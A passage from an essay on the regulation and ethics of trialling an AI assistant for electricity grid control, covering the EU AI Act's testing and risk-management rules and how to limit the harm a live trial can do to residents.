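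The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment. A supervised trial in a control room clearly fits this definition. Shadow operation probably does too, since the definition does not depend on whether anyone acts on the output. A replay on the developers' own computers probably does not fit.

Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. If the assistant belongs in that class, Article 60 sets conditions for testing it in the real world outside a regulatory sandbox (an environment that authorities supervise). The market surveillance authority must approve the provider's test plan, and qualified people must oversee the test. The test may last up to six months, with a possible extension of six more. Participants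 must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks and, before release, test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. For the grid assistant, such a threshold depends on the share of failures that are serious. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the developers would follow Article 9 by choice.

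### Whether staged release tests on the public

Residents of the region where the assistant first operates could object that the developers are using it as a test site. They did not agree to this, they carry the risk of a blackout, and most of the benefit may go to the company and its later customers. The consent rule in Article 60 does not fully address this objection, because it protects people who take part in the test, which seems to mean the operators and not everyone whose electricity depends on the line.

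Defenders of staged release can reply that some evidence can be gathered only in operation. Developers cannot establish from simulation, replay or shadow logs how the grid responds to the assistant's own actions, or how operators behave after months of relying on it. A car maker can use a test track, but there is no equivalent for a national grid. If the assistant is ever to operate, it must be used on the real grid for a first time, and the developers can choose only the conditions in which that happens.

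That reply holds if the assistant is ever to operate, but it does not show that the assistant is worth having, which somebody has to establish separately. It also does not justify using a trial to look for evidence that was available earlier. Developers who discover on a live grid that their software reads flows backwards have exposed people to a risk they could have avoided by using a test bench.

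The reply is much stronger when the developers limit the harm the trial can do. Suppose a supervised trial has put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and one failure in ten is serious. The developers should expect at most 0.1 serious failures in the next 100 cases and at most one in the next 1,000. They can approve the first 100 cases and decide about the rest after seeing the results. They can also leave out lines that supply hospitals, allow only actions that an operator can reverse within minutes, and keep reserve power ready. Someone outside the project should have the authority to stop the trial, under rules written before it starts.

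Some limits protect people but reduce what a trial can show. If the operator allows trials only on quiet days, residents are safer during the trial, but nobody learns how the assistant performs in a storm until it is in routine use and residents are exposed to any failures. It is better to limit the damage a failure can do than to avoid difficult situations. The operator could also allow trials during storms, but have an engineer recalculate every recommendation before anyone carries it out. The trial would take longer and cost more, but the burden would fall on the company instead of the residents.
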